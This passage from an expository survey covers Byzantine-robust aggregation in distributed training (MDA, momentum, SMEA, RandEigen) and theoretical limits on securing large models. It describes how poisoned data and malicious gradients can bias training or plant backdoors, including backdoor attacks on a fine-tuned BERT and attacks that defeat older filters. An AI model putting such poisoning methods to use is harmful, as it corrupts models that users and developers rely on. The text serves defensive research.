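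No rule can guarantee less than half of this bound. Suppose n−f workers send 0 and the other f send 1. If all the 0s are honest, the honest diameter is zero and the rule has to return 0. But if the 1s are honest and f of the 0s are false, the honest average is f/(n−f) and the honest diameter is 1. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so it must return 0 in the second case too, where its error is f/(n−f) times the diameter.

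The constant 2f/(n−f) does not depend on d, but with spread s in every coordinate the honest diameter is about √2·s√d, which brings back the √d factor in the 2018 noise condition.

### Why momentum replaced the noise condition

Farhadkhani and colleagues wrote that the field "arguably rests on fragile foundations", a criticism that included their own group's earlier work. The proofs for Krum, Brute and Bulyan all rely on a noise condition that is bound to fail near a solution. Other researchers had assumed particular noise distributions or a hard limit on the noise, which made their results difficult to compare.

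*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) had already described a setting in which the condition must fail. Honest workers in this setting add random noise to every gradient to protect the privacy of their data. The noise stays the same size while the true gradient shrinks, so no aggregation rule can meet the condition throughout training. In the experiments, some runs still reached reasonable accuracy even though the condition failed. With 6 Byzantine workers out of 15 and the strictest privacy setting, MDA did best of three rules against one attack, but no rule reached 60% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST against the attack of Baruch and colleagues.

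The 2022 paper needs only two standard assumptions, namely that the noise has a finite variance and that the gradient does not change too abruptly as the parameters change. It relies on momentum at the workers, which the group had tested in 2021 without a theoretical explanation. Each honest worker sends

mₜ = β·mₜ₋₁ + (1−β)·gₜ,

where gₜ is its new gradient and β is a number below 1. With β = 0.99, the noise in m eventually falls to about 7% of the noise in a single gradient. The honest vectors move closer together, and because MDA's error is at most a fixed multiple of their diameter, the attacker's room shrinks with it.

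The drawback of a large β is that m lags behind the current model, because it contains many gradients from earlier versions. Farhadkhani and colleagues balance the two effects by tying β to the learning rate. With smaller steps, the model changes more slowly, so old gradients stay accurate for longer and β can be closer to 1. They prove that, for any f below n/2, training for long enough can then make the expected squared length of the true gradient as small as desired. Krum's theorem had guaranteed only that training reaches a region where the gradient's length is at most η·s√d.

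Training time now depends on the dimension d. The bound is proportional to s√d/√T, where T is the number of steps, so a model with 100 times as many parameters needs about 100 times as many steps to reach the same bound if s stays fixed. The standard bound for averaging without an attack depends on d in the same way. The theorem does not resolve the 2018 objection that a model can converge and still be bad, and the authors acknowledge that training may get stuck at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the cost is not at a minimum. The theorem also assumes that all honest workers draw their data from the same distribution.

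Their experiments covered four attacks and six rules that satisfy a guarantee of this type. With 5 Byzantine workers and β = 0.99, these rules came close to the accuracy of training without an attack on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Without momentum, some attacks still did serious damage. They ran MDA only where the computation was feasible. In their largest setting, with 25 workers and f = 11, MDA would have to check about 4.5 million groups at every step.

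### Replacing the average with a median

In networks without a server, the nodes' vectors may never converge if each node finds the group with the smallest diameter but takes its geometric median instead of its average. Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning*.

A small example shows how this can happen. In a system of ten nodes, two are Byzantine, four honest nodes hold 0 and four honest nodes hold 1. One Byzantine node sends 0 only to the nodes that hold 0, and the other sends 1 only to the nodes that hold 1. Each honest node then has nine values, including its own, and must choose eight. Every group of eight has diameter 1, so a node that holds 0 may choose five zeros and three ones. The median of that group is 0, so the node stays at 0. The nodes that hold 1 can likewise stay at 1, however many rounds they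 run. If the nodes average the same groups instead, they move to 3/8 and 5/8, and the gap shrinks from 1 to 1/4 in one round.

The result therefore does not count against MDA itself. Cambus and colleagues wanted a median because it is less sensitive to outliers than a mean. In their experiments, with one Byzantine client out of ten, methods based on the geometric median withstood reversed gradients better than methods based on the mean. The algorithm they propose instead does converge, but it is guaranteed to approximate the honest clients' geometric median only to within a factor of 2√d, which is 2,000 for a model with a million parameters.

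## Whether very large models can be secured, 2022 to 2026

Momentum helps when honest gradients differ only through sampling noise, but not when honest participants have different data, because their gradients then differ no matter how many each worker averages. In *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022), El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and six co-authors, including Guerraoui, made this difficulty part of a far broader claim that nobody can build a very large model that is both highly accurate and secure. They call a model secure if malicious users cannot steer it with poisoned data and it does not leak private data.

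### The argument for impossibility

El-Mhamdi and colleagues start from three features of large models and their training data. First, ordinary users write most of the data, because trustworthy text is scarce. English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words and all books together have about 10¹³, while a billion people each writing a page a day would produce 10¹⁵ words in a decade. Second, large models memorise much of their training data, and their accuracy has tended to improve with size, so d, the number of parameters, is very large. Third, users differ, for example in how they complete "vaccines are", so a malicious user can be hard to tell from an honest one with unusual views.

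The authors then argue that secure training on such data is unlikely to be easier than secure mean estimation. Each training step averages vectors from many users. In the simplest learning problem, each user holds one vector, and the best model is the one that minimizes the sum of squared distances to those vectors, which is their mean. A method that solves every learning problem securely must therefore estimate a mean securely, so any limit on secure mean estimation also applies to that method.

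Their limit applies when N users, f of them malicious, each submit a vector of length at most Δ. No rule can guarantee an error much below Δ·f/(N−f). The proof is essentially the one that limits MDA, in which the same vectors could have come from two different honest groups. Here N−f users send −Δu and f users send Δu, where u is any vector of length 1. The two possible honest averages are 2Δ·f/(N−f) apart, so any rule's error is at least half that distance in one of the two cases.

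As an example, they take a model with d = 10¹² parameters and one malicious user in 1,000, and assume that Δ is about √d, or 10⁶. The error is then at least about 1,000, and its square at least about 10⁶.

For privacy, they use an older result on differential privacy, which requires that removing one user's data hardly change the outcome. The squared error is at least of order dΔ²/N², ignoring logarithmic factors and the strength of the privacy guarantee. If Δ again grows like √d, this becomes d²/N², so an accurate model needs far more users than parameters, and no developer has trillions of users.

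El-Mhamdi and colleagues therefore called for a moratorium on deploying and commercialising large models at scale. They wanted regulators to presume that such models break the law until developers prove otherwise, and they recommended certifying the people who provide data. They dismissed fine-tuning and hidden instructions to the model as "alchemical fixes" that offer no guarantee.

### How much the bound proves

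All the vectors in the proof lie on a single line, so the argument also works for a model with one parameter. Dimension enters only through the assumption that Δ grows like √d, which is true if the typical entry of a user's vector stays the same size as the model grows. El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume this without measuring it.

The figure of 10⁶ also seems less alarming when compared with the length of the vectors. In the example, they are 10⁶ long, so an error of 1,000 is 0.1% of their length, the same as the share of malicious users. If the server shortens every vector to length Δ, even plain averaging has an error of at most 2Δ·f/N, which is less than twice the theoretical minimum.

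An error of 0.1% can still matter when honest users nearly cancel each other out. Suppose 500 users send Δu and 500 send −Δu, and one of the thousand is malicious. The honest average points toward −Δu if the malicious user is among the first 500 and toward Δu otherwise, and no aggregation rule can distinguish the two cases. Malicious users can thus determine the outcome when honest users are almost evenly split, but the theorem does not show that they can overturn a clear majority.

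The step from mean estimation to large models is weaker still. It shows that no method can secure every learning problem, but some method might still secure a particular one, such as predicting text. The authors write that secure training is "very unlikely" to be easier than mean estimation, which is an argument from plausibility. They also accept that training can resist poisoning when most users are honest and each provides enough data from the same distribution, so by their account size alone does not make a model insecure.

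### Looking for the direction of greatest variance

Results from robust statistics suggest the opposite. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) lists four aggregation rules that measure how widely the vectors spread in every direction, not only along each coordinate. If a fraction ε of the vectors is false, the error of these rules is of order √ε times the largest spread of the honest vectors in any one direction, with no separate factor of √d.

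If a fraction ε of the vectors are false, then to shift the average by δ they must be about δ/ε away from the honest average in a common direction, which adds about δ²/ε to the variance in that direction. With 1% false vectors, a shift as large as the honest spread adds 100 times the honest variance. The server therefore finds the direction of greatest variance, removes vectors that lie far out along it, and repeats this until no direction has unusually large variance. In principle this exposes both a large error in one coordinate and small errors in all of them, as long as the false vectors share the same error.

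However, the spread of the honest gradients can itself grow with √d. A set of 101 honest gradients can vary along at most 100 orthogonal directions, so the largest directional variance is at least a hundredth of the total. With a million parameters and independent noise of standard deviation s per coordinate, the total noise is 1,000·s and the largest directional spread is about 100·s. Measuring the largest directional spread instead of the total distance gains a factor of roughly √n, where n is the number of gradients. This gain is large when the server compares thousands of gradients but small when it has a dozen workers.

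Guerraoui's group produced a rule of this kind in 2023. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, call it smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA) and credit MDA as the inspiration. The server again averages one group of n−f gradients, but it chooses the group whose variance in its most variable direction is smallest. The squared error is at most κ times the largest directional variance of the honest gradients, where

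κ = ( 4f / (n−f) ) · ( 1 + f / (n−2f) )².

With 11 workers and f = 2, SMEA's κ is about 1.47, so its error is at most 1.21 times the largest directional spread. For a million parameters with independent noise, the nine honest gradients have a directional spread of about 333·s, which gives a bound of about 400·s, compared with about 630·s for MDA. With so few workers, SMEA's bound still depends on d.

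### The cost, and a faster rule

The direct way to find the direction of greatest variance is to build a table of d² entries recording how each pair of coordinates varies together. For a million parameters, the table has 10¹² entries, and extracting the direction takes on the order of d³, or 10¹⁸, operations. SMEA repeats this for every group, so Allouah and colleagues put its worst-case running time at the number of groups times d³.

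With few workers, the server can avoid most of this work. It can compute the inner product of every pair of gradients once, in about n²d operations, and obtain each group's largest variance from the resulting, much smaller table. It must still search through all the groups, and that search grows exponentially with f, as it does for MDA. Rules that filter out vectors one round at a time avoid the search, but n²d operations is also a lot of computation when n is in the many thousands.

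Choudhary and colleagues found that an attack on the practical versions of these rules brings back the factor √d. Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, responded with RandEigen, whose running time grows almost in proportion to n·d:

1. The server uses a random projection to compress each gradient to a number of entries that grows only with the logarithm of d. The projection roughly preserves distances.
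2. It estimates the direction of greatest variance among the compressed gradients.
3. It removes gradients at random, with a higher probability the farther out they lie in that direction.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the greatest variance stops changing, or until it reaches a limit on rounds or removals. Then it averages the original gradients that remain.

Unlike older filters, RandEigen does not need to know the honest variance in advance. In tests with 20% malicious participants, Lee and colleagues used the attack that had defeated the earlier practical versions. The table gives the accuracy of the trained models.

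| Task | Averaging, no attack | Averaging, attacked | Older filter, attacked | RandEigen, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.5% | 10.0% | 9.8% | 93.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 81.1% | 8.8% | 10.1% | 76.8% |
| Sentiment of sentences (BERT) | 94.5% | 44.8% | 43.7% | 92.7% |

The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a language model with about 134 million parameters, with 20 participants for 20 steps. RandEigen took about two seconds per step, while the older filters took more than 30 seconds and averaging took about a hundredth of a second. RandEigen cut the success rate of a backdoor from 100% to 6.6%.

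RandEigen's guarantee is much weaker than these results. Lee and colleagues prove that if ε, the fraction of false gradients, is at most 1/12, the expected error is at most √20·(2/ε + 2) times the largest directional spread. This factor rises from 116 at ε = 1/12 to 188 at 5% and 903 at 1%, even though fewer attackers should do less harm. Simple rules that treat each coordinate separately have an error of order √(εd), which is 100 for ε = 1% and a million parameters. Ignoring constants, RandEigen's bound is better at ε = 1% only above about 80 million parameters.

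The tests also do not show how RandEigen would fare against an attacker who had adapted to it, because the most damaging attack exploited the sharp thresholds of the older filters, which RandEigen lacks. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an attack might succeed without biasing any single step very much. Baruch and colleagues had used small errors of that kind to plant backdoors in 2019.

### Differences between honest users remain

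A better aggregation rule cannot remove the error caused by real differences between users. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, proved that momentum eliminates the lasting error from sampling noise, but that the error from heterogeneity is unavoidable for the training methods they studied. This supports the part of the impossibility argument about varied users.

Allouah and colleagues had already separated the roles of heterogeneity and dimension. They studied training in which each worker also hides its data from the server, and proved that the final error has at least three parts. Privacy alone adds an error that grows with the dimension d. Robustness alone adds an error of order (f/n)·G², where G² is the average squared distance between an honest worker's gradient and the honest mean. Combining the two adds a further error that does not contain d. Dimension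 therefore directly increases the error from privacy, but affects the error from robustness only if it increases G. Their privacy standard protects individual data points. This is easier than protecting everything a user has contributed, which the 2022 argument requires.

### False messages and poisoned data

Byzantine workers can send any vector. A company that trains a model on its own machines faces a more limited attacker, who can plant false text in the training data but cannot choose the gradients that the machines compute from it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues played down this difference, citing a proof by members of the group that, for linear and logistic regression with a personal model for each user, poisoned data can do as much harm as any gradient attack.

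*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) finds a difference in how well models perform on new data. It studies how much a model trained with SMEA can change when one honest training example changes. A large change means the model may do much worse on new data than on its training data. Nirupam Gupta, who co-wrote the SMEA paper, is a co-author, but Guerraoui is not.

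For convex cost functions, whose only flat points are minima, they proved that poisoned data adds instability at most proportional to f/(n−f). This bound holds for any rule that averages n−f gradients, including MDA. Byzantine workers can add more instability, of order √(f/(n−2f)). These workers can watch the training and change their messages in response, whereas poisoners must choose their data beforehand and their gradients must still follow from the cost function.

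The proof for Byzantine workers holds only when at least a third of the workers are Byzantine (f ≥ n/3). In simulations with 15 workers, Boudou and colleagues saw the same gap with fewer attackers, but they could not prove whether it is more than a constant factor. Neither bound depends on the model's dimension, d. For a large model trained in one company's data centre, the group's Byzantine guarantees may therefore be based on a stronger attacker than the model faces.

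### Poisoned data and model size

Lê-Nguyên Hoang, another author of the impossibility paper, tried to show directly that larger models are easier to poison. Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, considered linear and logistic regression with H honest and P poisoned examples. The defence was either the geometric median or a mean of shortened gradients. He proved that poisoners can make almost any model they choose a resting point of training once the number of parameters reaches

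D ≥ 169·H²/P².

With 100 honest examples for each poisoned one, the threshold is about 1.7 million parameters. The idea is that in many dimensions an honest example's gradient is almost perpendicular to the right direction, so one example gives little information about it. The gradients of poisoned examples can all point the same way, which makes each about √D times as influential as an honest example.

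This result is stronger than the 2022 bound, since the attacker gains control of the whole model and the proof depends on dimension. It is also narrower, because it assumes that honest inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, and at a ratio of 100 to 1 the constants in the proof require more than 70 billion honest examples. Neither defence searches for the direction of greatest variance. Hoang suspects that the limit holds for any reasonable rule, but did not prove it.

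In 2025, Souly and colleagues argued that a successful attack on a language model may need only a nearly constant number of poisoned samples, not a fixed share of the data, according to *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026). The impossibility bound does not capture this danger. If the number of poisoned samples stays the same while the data set grows, f/(N−f) shrinks towards zero, and so does the guaranteed error unless Δ grows as fast. A backdoor can still work because it needs to change the model's behaviour only on rare inputs.

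Halder and colleagues studied general damage instead of backdoors. They trained language models from scratch with different shares of corrupted text and compared each with a clean model of the same design. They measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text was roughly C·εᵃ, where ε is the corrupted share and the exponent a is not a whole number.

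In a standard smooth model of training, the exponent a would normally be 2, so a tenfold cut in poison would reduce the damage a hundredfold. The proposed explanation for the discrepancy is a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information, so cutting off extremes limits the poison but also discards some of that information. For one plausible strength of this effect, a is 1 when data is abundant and 0.5 when the numbers of parameters and examples grow together. At 0.5, a tenfold cut in poison reduces the damage only about threefold.

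Both C and a increased with model size in their experiments. A larger C means more damage, but a larger a makes the damage fall faster as the poisoned share shrinks. Poisoning could therefore damage larger models more than smaller ones at high poison rates, but less at very low rates.
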